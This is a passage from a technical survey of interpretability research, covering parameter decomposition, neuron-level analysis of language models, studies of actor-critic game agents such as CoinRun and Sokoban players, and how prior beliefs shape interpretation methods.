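where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 always stays in full, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Training penalises three things: components that don't add up to the original weights, outputs that change when the components shrink, and high importance values. The cheapest solution gives a component high importance only on inputs where the network needs it.

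Removing all the unimportant components at once doesn't reveal whether they cancel each other out. Suppose that training splits a weight of 1 into components of 1, 5 and −5. Removing both 5 and −5 leaves the output unchanged, so they look harmless, but removing only one changes the weight to −4 or 6. Random shrinking reveals such cancellations and so discourages them during training.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the stochastic method on toy networks with known mechanisms. It recovered the right components in all of them, including one that stores more features than it has neurons and others with mechanisms spread over several layers. The earlier method was too difficult to apply to the harder examples.

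### From random to adversarial removal

Random shrinking can miss errors that build up over many components. Suppose that, of 100 supposedly unimportant components, 50 each add 0.1 to an output and 50 each subtract 0.1. Their total contribution is zero whether all are present or all are absent. Shrinking each one by a random amount typically changes the output by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that subtract changes it by 5.

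*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore uses an adversarial version, which searches for the values of $r_c$ that damage the output most and trains the components to withstand them. This training supports a stronger claim about what the network is doing on an input, because any set of components that includes the important ones should give roughly the same output. It also makes explanations of different inputs easier to combine.

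Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to an entire four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The components reproduced the model's behaviour better than transcoders did with the same number of active parts, under standard training objectives. They were about as readable as transcoder features and less prone to feature splitting, in which one feature breaks up into many narrow ones as the number of available features grows.

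The most distinctive results are in attention, where weight components typically spread over several heads, so an explanation that uses heads as its units would divide a single computation among them. For example, one query component is active on certain linking verbs and, together with a key component, detects "it" followed by such a verb.

The researchers also traced how components interact when the model chooses a gendered possessive pronoun and when it closes brackets. They then used what they learned to rewrite by hand the part of the model's algorithm involved in predicting emotions. This is a good test of an explanation because a person has to predict what new weights will do. They present the edit as a proof of concept, and making one planned change is much easier than explaining everything the model does.

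The method assumes that a network is modular, with different parts at work on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that if a network used all its mechanisms on every input, it couldn't be split into separate functional units. The method assumes little else about architecture, since convolutional and recurrent layers also have weight matrices. It is hard to apply to large networks because every training step has to test how the components affect the whole network's output.

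Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached larger models by training against the output of a single matrix instead. Their reconstruction of the matrix's output is

$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if a learned feature of the activations is present and 0 otherwise. They train the features and the weight components together, so each component has a feature that shows when the model uses it. A transcoder is a special case of this scheme, in which the direction that detects the feature is also the direction that the component reads.

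They tested the method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. An AI judge saw five texts, four on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. In a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the judge succeeded 62% of the time with the new method and 20% with the adversarial method, the same as guessing.

In their work on larger models, Cao and colleagues left out the requirements that the components add up to the weights and withstand arbitrary removal, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Picking out the odd text shows that a component is readable, but the omitted requirements were the main reason to think that the components were the network's own mechanisms. The largest language model that anyone has decomposed as a whole in this way has only 67 million parameters.

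### The return to neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes one result of the adversarial method as evidence for using neurons as the parts of an explanation. Linsefors worked on that study, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs performed many more computations than they have neurons, a method that allows extra components might be expected to find them, though it could miss rare ones. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, which has a much greater need for compression, but thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

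In many current models, a neuron has two parts that multiply together:

$$h=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(p\cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and $g$ and $p$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. The neuron adds $h\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector, so it can add $w$ in some contexts and subtract it in others. Researchers often study the two signs of $h$, or poles, separately.

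Neurons have a mathematical advantage over arbitrary directions in a layer. One could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. This doesn't work inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. So if any axes there are natural, they are the neurons' own.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think earlier comparisons made neurons look bad because they used the outputs of MLPs, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with a faster attribution method that holds quantities such as the attention percentages fixed.

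Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". The researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms and replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation. They then computed

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{difference with the circuit}-\text{difference with no neurons}}{\text{difference with the full model}-\text{difference with no neurons}}$$

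where "no neurons" means that every neuron has its average value. If the three differences are 3.6, 0 and 4, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. A good circuit must also be complete, so removing it should do as much damage as removing everything.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. These circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, and they left no reconstruction error. In another task, the model was given a city and had to name the capital of its state. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing those neurons altered the answer. The agreement circuits include only neurons, so they don't explain how attention carries information from the subject to the verb.

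### One job or several

Cammarata's essay on vision networks also reports preliminary checks of a language model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

These percentages depend on the threshold between strong and weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so it may have one function or several related ones. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and advises readers to treat the numbers as a rough guide.

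*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more controlled evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and one shared expert is always on. When the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role.

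They then used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is quite easy, since random text is seldom related to a neuron's subject. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description for each token. This undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. Agents could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

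Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model name both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel by contributing "John", although the inputs have little in common. The name was missing from an automated description of what activates the neuron.

In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different contexts, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons contribute only one. They also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to it. Such facts can still be interpreted, but explaining one takes more than finding a single neuron.

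### Larger models use more neurons

The figure of 320 neurons comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It counted how many neurons each model needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% limit.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many. The table gives the results for the four families that are not mixture-of-experts models.

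| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from how the study sets its limit. Larger models have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% of that loss allows less damage in absolute terms. This is unlikely to account for a twentyfold increase.

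The study also qualifies the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons their procedure keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

A router can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends only certain kinds of token to an expert, the expert's neurons will respond to a narrow range of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router. The study didn't repeat this check on the Goodfire model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

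The choice of texts also matters, because a description that works on ordinary text could fail on harder examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation would also be most useful in these cases, because people can't easily guess what the model will do.

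### Readable parts and explained computations

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what makes a part readable. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five tests researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or can't be split further. The paper argues that a unit has a single meaning if and only if it corresponds to one variable that matters causally and splitting it further doesn't improve the explanation.

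These tests can conflict. The "John" neuron fails the test of coherent inputs, since a password program and a Gospel have nothing obvious in common, but it may well pass the test of a single causal role. Conversely, a learned feature may respond to a clear topic even in a random network, where it plays no useful role.

Readable parts can be useful without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods do. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Both uses require knowing what a neuron does, but not how it fits into the rest of the computation.

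Potts objected that Cammarata's essay is a hunch, but this has less force against Tigges and colleagues, who tested their descriptions with predictions. Hilton's objection to the essay, that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of how leading models work, is harder to answer with better descriptions. The largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, and reading their descriptions at one per second would take more than three days. Particular behaviours such as verb agreement involve far fewer neurons, but someone has to choose those behaviours first.

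A list of descriptions also leaves out how the parts combine. In the modular addition network, the researchers had formulas for the neurons that added up to a score for every possible answer. Nobody can add up phrases such as "contributes John" and "responds to the Titanic" to get a probability for the next word. Calculating that probability would require knowing how strong each contribution is, how attention moves it, and how later layers respond to the total.

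## Which methods extend to actor-critic agents?

Actor-critic agents consist of the same kinds of layers as other networks, so researchers can apply ablation, activation patching, probes and learned features to them without modification. But researchers have to explain something different, because the value the critic should predict depends on how the actor chooses actions.

Take an agent in a world with two places. In the hall, it can press a button for a reward of 1 or wait for nothing, and it stays in the hall either way. In the yard, it can only walk to the hall, which gives no reward. If the agent presses the button with probability $p$ and the discount is 0.9, the correct predictions of future reward satisfy

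$$V(\text{hall})=p+0.9\,V(\text{hall}),\qquad V(\text{yard})=0.9\,V(\text{hall})$$

so $V(\text{hall})=10p$ and $V(\text{yard})=9p$. For an agent that always presses the button, the values are 10 and 9. For one that presses it half the time, they are 5 and 4.5. The correct value of the yard has halved, although the world is the same and the agent has no choice to make in the yard.

A critic's target, unlike the correct label for a photograph of a dog, changes during training because it depends on the policy, the actor's rule for choosing actions. An explanation of a critic therefore has to specify the policy. Editing the actor can also make an accurate critic inaccurate.

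After training, the actor normally chooses actions alone, so deleting the critic's output would not change the agent's behavior. But the critic influenced the actor during training, which compared the result of each action with the critic's prediction. If the two share layers, training the critic to reduce its errors also changed weights that the actor uses.

The agent's actions also determine its later inputs. An agent that starts in the hall never sees the yard, so its critic learns nothing about the yard. This complicates ablation because removing a part can change one early move, after which the agent may spend the rest of the game in situations it would otherwise never have met. The final score then combines the part's direct effect with the effects of those situations. Comparing the original and edited networks on the same fixed inputs avoids this problem, but doesn't show how the edit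 affects a whole game.

### Shared and separate layers

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the actor and critic have separate layers. They trained agents with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. They analyzed the agents' features using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. The table shows how the information in the separate actor and critic features differed from the information in shared features.

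| What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues argue that a shared set of features generally can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic. They give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs features that distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject. The critic has to predict the total future reward, which also depends on how many parts are left. A feature in a shared layer may therefore be there mainly for the critic, so finding it is weak evidence about how the agent chooses actions.

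They also found that a separate critic tends to bias the actor's training towards policies that make the critic's task easier. Some training objectives improved the critic's predictions but could prevent the actor from reaching the best policy. Even an explanation of every weight in the trained actor would not include this influence.

### What a critic responds to in CoinRun

In the most detailed study of a critic, from 2020, researchers at OpenAI examined an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which it has to avoid enemies, buzzsaws and chasms to reach a coin at the end of each level. The agent was a convolutional network without memory. It received one 64-by-64 image at a time and had nine outputs for the actions and one for the critic, all computed from the same last hidden layer. The coin was the only reward, so the critic's output was roughly the probability of finishing the level, slightly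 discounted for delay.

The researchers used integrated gradients, with a layer of zeros as the baseline, to attribute this prediction to activations in the third of five convolutional layers. They then grouped channels that tended to receive attribution together. Feature visualisation had produced only clouds of colour, so they looked at the parts of game images that activated each group most to see what it responded to. They found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Coins usually raised the predicted chance of success and enemies lowered it.

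This explained some of the critic's mistakes. At one point, the prediction rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. Neither error affected the agent's behaviour.

The scores sometimes had an unexpected sign, which the researchers think may come from correlations in the game. Suppose the coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of a level, and the prediction should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The critic could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions fit the training levels equally well, but they would give different predictions for a coin without a wall.

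To test the features, the researchers edited the network. If $v$ is a feature's direction, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

which removes that direction from the next layer's input. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
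|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The effects were specific, except for more collisions with right-moving enemies in the last row, perhaps because enemies can change direction. But the agent wasn't completely blind to buzzsaws. When the researchers made them invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed 32% of levels because of them, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

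The researchers had found the features through the critic, but this test measured what the actor did. It worked because the actor and critic share these layers. The results are good evidence that the features detect the objects and that the actor uses these features, but the test didn't examine how the critic combines them into a probability.

### Readable features and varied levels

The researchers also trained agents on different numbers of levels. Two of the researchers then judged how many of each network's features made sense. For each number of levels, the table gives the average of their ratings across two agents.

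| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of them, but its critic's prediction rose smoothly during each level. The critic seemed to have memorised how many steps were left, using irrelevant objects in the background. The researchers proposed that readable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training data is varied enough at the features' level of abstraction. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules. This would explain why the researchers could read the layer that detects objects but not the layers before and after it.

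The evidence is suggestive at best, and the researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven". In an agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other only 8.75%. They could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. If the hypothesis is right, separate critics may be harder to read than actors, since Garcin and colleagues found that these critics carry more information about particular training levels.

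### Steering an agent through a maze

Later studies of game-playing agents have mostly concentrated on the actor. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional agent with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

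About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's position. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. At the point where the two routes parted, this changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, along with some other information.

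They also set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still. This suggests that the network has other ways of finding the cheese, just as the CoinRun agent has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Steering shows that a channel influences the route but doesn't explain how the later layers turn a position into a series of moves.

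In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) tried to answer this kind of question from the weights. They replaced an agent's ReLU layers with bilinear ones, which break down exactly into patterns that raise or lower an output. The bilinear agents matched or outperformed ReLU agents on four Procgen games. However, their critics left more variance unexplained than the ReLU critics did, so the good performance came from the actors.

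The researchers trained a linear probe to detect cheese at one position in a maze and then decomposed the layer that feeds the probe. The strongest positive pattern responded most to the cheese but also to other things, and the strongest negative pattern cancelled much of that extra response. This explains how the layer isolates the cheese, although the probe's main direction accounted for only 30% of its variance.

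In one ablation, the agent kept its full performance when the researchers kept two patterns per channel. This is less informative than it looks, because a channel that multiplies two weighted sums has only two patterns. The agent also solved nearly all mazes when they kept just one pattern for each action in the final hidden layer, which is a better result. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

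### A plan for pushing boxes

The fullest account of an actor-critic agent is of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has about 1.3 million parameters and three recurrent convolutional layers, which run three times before each move. Its state has the same layout as the board, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square.

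DRC agents solve more levels if they get a few extra steps to compute before moving. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan that could explain this. They trained linear probes to predict, from the network's state at one square, which way the agent would next enter that square and which way it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all squares traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends and became more accurate when the agent had extra steps.

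The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built simple levels by hand, each with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the state so that it represented the long route. Doing this in the third layer made the agent itself take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

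Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the probe's prediction changed a box's direction as intended 49% of the time. They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, despite a small penalty for every step. Its plan improves faster than usual while it circles, and forcing it to wait six steps removed about 75% of the early circling.

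A probe can show that a network represents a plan without showing the algorithm that produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe, because individual channels represent it. For example, a "box-right" channel is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box right. Of the 96 channels, 59 represent parts of paths, 16 represent objects or directly specify the next move, and 21 have no clear interpretation. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

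Because the plan is in single channels, the weights between them are readable. Leaving out the gates and most channels, the update of a box-right channel $R$ at column $x$ is roughly

$$R(x)\leftarrow g\big(R(x)+a\,R(x-1)+b\,R(x+1)-c\,\text{wall}(x)-d\,D(x)\big)$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive, $g$ is a nonlinear function and $D$ is the box-down channel. A box pushed right from one square arrives at the next, so the $a$ term extends a path forward from a box. The $b$ term extends one backward from a target. Walls contribute negative values, which spread back along the path through the same weights and erase a route that leads nowhere. The last term makes competing directions suppress each other, so the stronger one wins. Weaker connections allow a path to turn when it can't go straight on.

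The researchers tested these claims by changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the down and right channels left both routes active. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 allowed the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. For boards as large as 40-by-40, they had to replace the original output layers with a simple readout of the next action. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting weights.

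The 2024 study found no sign that the agent compares the values of several plans and picks the best. The later analysis of the weights helps explain this by showing that the agent does choose between competing routes, but without scoring them by length. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. This explains much more than steering does, and it applies to many levels because the same weights act on every square at every step. The explanation is still partial because 21 channels remain uninterpreted, and it depends on a task in which the network's state can line up with the board.

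The critic is less well understood. In the 2024 study, linear probes on the state averaged over the whole board explained 95.2% to 99.5% of the variance in the critic's output, depending on the layer. Probes on a single square explained 41.0% to 79.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the board-wide probes count the squares the agent will step on, since each step lowers the reward. The 2025 paper says that the critic "likely counts" active squares in the path channels. This is plausible, and one could test it by erasing some planned squares and checking whether the predicted reward rises by the right amount.

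### Sparse autoencoders on agents

Sparse autoencoders did little to help explain the Sokoban agent. Taufeeque and colleagues trained them on each layer's 32 channels, but every readable feature they found was already present in a single channel. The autoencoder features for the next move were also, on average, 5.9 points less accurate than the channels on a 100-point scale. Learned features should help more when a network mixes several quantities in each channel.

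*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the policy of another agent, which chooses shapes and buckets in a game. Training also rewards the autoencoder for features that predict the agent's actions. This helps find features relevant to behaviour, but it makes their relation to actions weaker evidence about how the policy works.

Interpretability methods have also been applied to robot controllers that take camera images and written instructions. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that such a policy may not represent any clean, meaningful concepts, and selects features by comparing them with events in the robot's behaviour. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests whether a policy uses a feature by holding that feature at a high value while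 the policy runs. These methods do not need a critic, so they extend work on actors but provide little evidence about actor-critic agents in particular.

### The critics that help train language models

Language models can be actors too. Each token is an action, and the reward often comes at the end, for example for a correct answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the critic is often an extra output on the language model. It can also be a separate network of the same size, as in *T1* (2026), which trains the critic before it starts updating the actor.

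A critic differs from a reward model, which scores finished answers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that the reward model stays fixed while the critic has to follow the changing policy. *TPPO* (2026) derives that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the critic's squared error is smallest when it predicts the proportion of continuations that succeed. It also notes that this target moves as the actor improves, so the same half-finished proof could have a correct value of 0.3 early in training and 0.8 later.

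There is little evidence about how these critics work internally, and most findings concern their outputs. In preliminary experiments, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a critic's prediction did not fall at the step where the model made an error that later led to a contradiction. The paper compares the critic to a "semantic classifier" and attributes the result to its training target, which is final success rather than the correctness of each step. The training target does not fully explain the result, because a perfect critic's prediction would still fall at an error that made failure more likely, unless the model usually corrected such errors. Examining the critic's activations at the faulty step could show whether it had detected the error.

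*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a much smaller critic, a plain multilayer network, to help choose which sparse autoencoder features to strengthen in a language model. The paper tracks the critic's predictions as the model writes an answer. Weight-based methods might suit such a critic, although its inputs come from a much larger network.

The actor may already contain much of the information a critic has to learn. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations and measures of its uncertainty about each token to fit a linear probe that predicts how often the model will solve a problem. Across several tasks and four models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, the probe was about as accurate as a separate critic and often more accurate. The probe had an advantage because it also had access to an attempted answer. Like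 other probes, it doesn't show whether the actor uses the information the probe detects.

Choi and colleagues used this probe in place of a critic during training. GRPO, a popular training method, also has no critic. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same problem. For models trained this way, researchers have only the actor to explain, though its training still depended on which answers it happened to produce.

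## What must be believed before the network is examined?

Suppose a network receives 5 and 3 and returns 5. It could be returning the larger number, copying the first or always returning 5. More tests would rule out the last two, but endless other functions would match any number of tests and differ on other inputs. After a few dozen tests, most people would still conclude that the network returns the larger number, because they think it is far more likely to compute that than a contrived formula that matches the tests.

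This preference is a prior belief, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine it with evidence. Let $E$ be a proposed explanation and $N$ the evidence about the network, such as its outputs, activations or weights. Then

$$\log P(E\mid N)=\log P(N\mid E)+\log P(E)+\text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the explanation's fit, or how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were correct. The second is how probable the explanation was before seeing the evidence. ARC's surprise accounting adds two similar quantities, both measured in bits.

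Evidence can outweigh a prior belief only if the rival explanations fit it differently. If they fit the evidence equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior, and more evidence of the same kind won't change the result.

A method's priors are usually implicit in the formulas it can return or the penalty it minimises. A mistaken prior does limited harm if the method visibly fails, but more if it still returns a tidy answer.

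### Guessing the form of the function

An interpretation network is a neural network that takes another network's weights and biases as input and returns a formula. Bartelt, Marton and Stuckenschmidt (2020), in *xRAI*, built interpretation networks for two families of function. For each family, they generated at least 50,000 random functions, trained a small network on each, and then trained the interpretation network to turn each small network's weights into the right formula. The trained interpretation network can then explain a new network in one step, without running the new network on any input.

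The output is a formula written as a list of numbers. For true-or-false functions, each number is 1 if the answer is "true" for one combination of inputs and 0 if it is "false", so "both inputs are true" becomes 0, 0, 0, 1. For cubic polynomials, the numbers are the coefficients. The networks being explained had one hidden layer and roughly 500 to 3,400 weights and biases in total. In the table, random guessing would get 50% of the true-or-false entries right.

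| Inputs | Hidden neurons, true-or-false | Entries right | Hidden neurons, cubic | Average error | Error when guessing coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 100% | 175 | 2.43 | 14.94 |
| 5 | 160 | 100% | 280 | 3.47 | 16.55 |
| 6 | 320 | 88% | 420 | 4.91 | 18.97 |

The perfect score with four inputs is not very impressive, because only 65,536 such functions exist and the training set covered more than half of them. With five inputs there are over 4 billion functions, so the interpretation network must have learned something general. With six inputs, a typical formula is wrong on about 8 of the 64 input combinations.

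The formulas were also closer to the intended functions than the networks were. An interpretation network for cubics can only return cubics, so it tends to correct a network's mistakes. This suits Bartelt and colleagues, who want to recover the function a network was supposed to learn. But it hides the network's errors from anyone who wants to know what the network does, as did the automata that Omlin and Giles extracted.

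In all these experiments the chosen family was the right one, Bartelt and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose instead that someone gives the cubic version a network that returns the larger of two numbers between −1 and 1. The best it could do is a formula such as

$$\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}+\frac18$$

In that range the formula is never off by more than 1/8, and no cubic does better, so it would look like a decent explanation. But it contains no comparison, and it fails badly on larger numbers, giving about 30 for 10 and 0.

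A reviewer of *Explanations for Neural Networks by Neural Networks*, a later paper on the method, brought up deep convolutional networks. The researchers agreed that polynomials would struggle to match these networks. They attributed this to the choice of polynomials rather than to the method, which could use another family of functions. This is fair, but someone still has to know which family to use.

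*NN2Poly* derives a polynomial from the weights of a multilayer network. It replaces each activation function with a Taylor expansion, a polynomial that matches the function near one point, and works out the coefficients layer by layer. Deriving the polynomial needs no training examples, but the expansions must be accurate for the values the activation functions receive. The method also constrains the network during training to keep the calculation manageable, so it is less suited to networks that have already been trained.

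### Decision trees and the data behind them

In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) switched from polynomials to decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. They wanted to explain networks trained on confidential records, such as medical or banking data. The usual approach is to run the network on many inputs and fit a tree to its outputs, but without the real records, someone has to make up the inputs.

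The method was tested on eight datasets with 9 to 23 input variables. Its trees agreed with the networks on 86.2% of real cases on average, compared with 73.2% for trees built using the best way of making up inputs. With "soft" trees, which combine all the variables at each branch, the figures were 92.1% and 82.8%.

The interpretation network isn't given the real records either, but its training builds in assumptions about what data look like. In an earlier version of the method, the example networks learned from random functions of the same family as the explanations, on evenly spread inputs. The new version drew the inputs from five kinds of distribution with random settings. When Marton and colleagues went back to the old training examples, average agreement for ordinary trees fell from 86.2% to 50.7%. On a set of loan applications, it fell from 100% to 13%. Soft trees lost only about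 6 points. The functions and the inputs both changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

Marton and colleagues also give an example in which made-up inputs led to a misleading tree. The network predicted whether credit card customers would default. The tree first split customers by whether a past payment had exceeded 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000 customers. It matched the network's predictions on 82.7% of the made-up inputs but only 25.3% of the real ones. Nobody could have noticed this difference without the real records.

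The interpretation network's tree used late payments, which is much more sensible, and agreed with the network on 75.8% of real cases. That is only about one percentage point better than a tree that always predicts "no default". The misleading tree predicted "default" for nearly everyone, so its 25.3% agreement is roughly how often the network predicts default, and a tree that always predicted "no default" would agree with the network on about 74.7% of cases.

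### Programs for transformers

Transformers have their own family of programs, those written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. A tool called Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to produce many pairs of programs and weights, then trained a model to recover the programs from the weights. The model reproduced over 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. Compiled weights have an unusually simple form, so these results are little evidence that the method would work on trained weights.

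*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a whole trained transformer as a RASP program that does the same thing, then uses interventions to look for a small part of the program that is sufficient. On small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, this often produced simple programs when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

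This is a safer way to use a prior belief, because the full program describes the transformer faithfully whether or not its algorithm is simple. The belief in simplicity is used only in the search for a smaller program. If the transformer has no simple algorithm, that search should fail to find a short program that works, whereas an interpretation network would still return a formula.

### Sparsity as a prior

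A sparse autoencoder has no formula for the whole network, but it does have a prior about features. Its loss, a squared error plus a penalty on the features' strengths, follows from two assumptions. The first is that a layer's activations are a sum of features plus Gaussian noise:

$$x=\sum_i f_i d_i+\text{noise}$$

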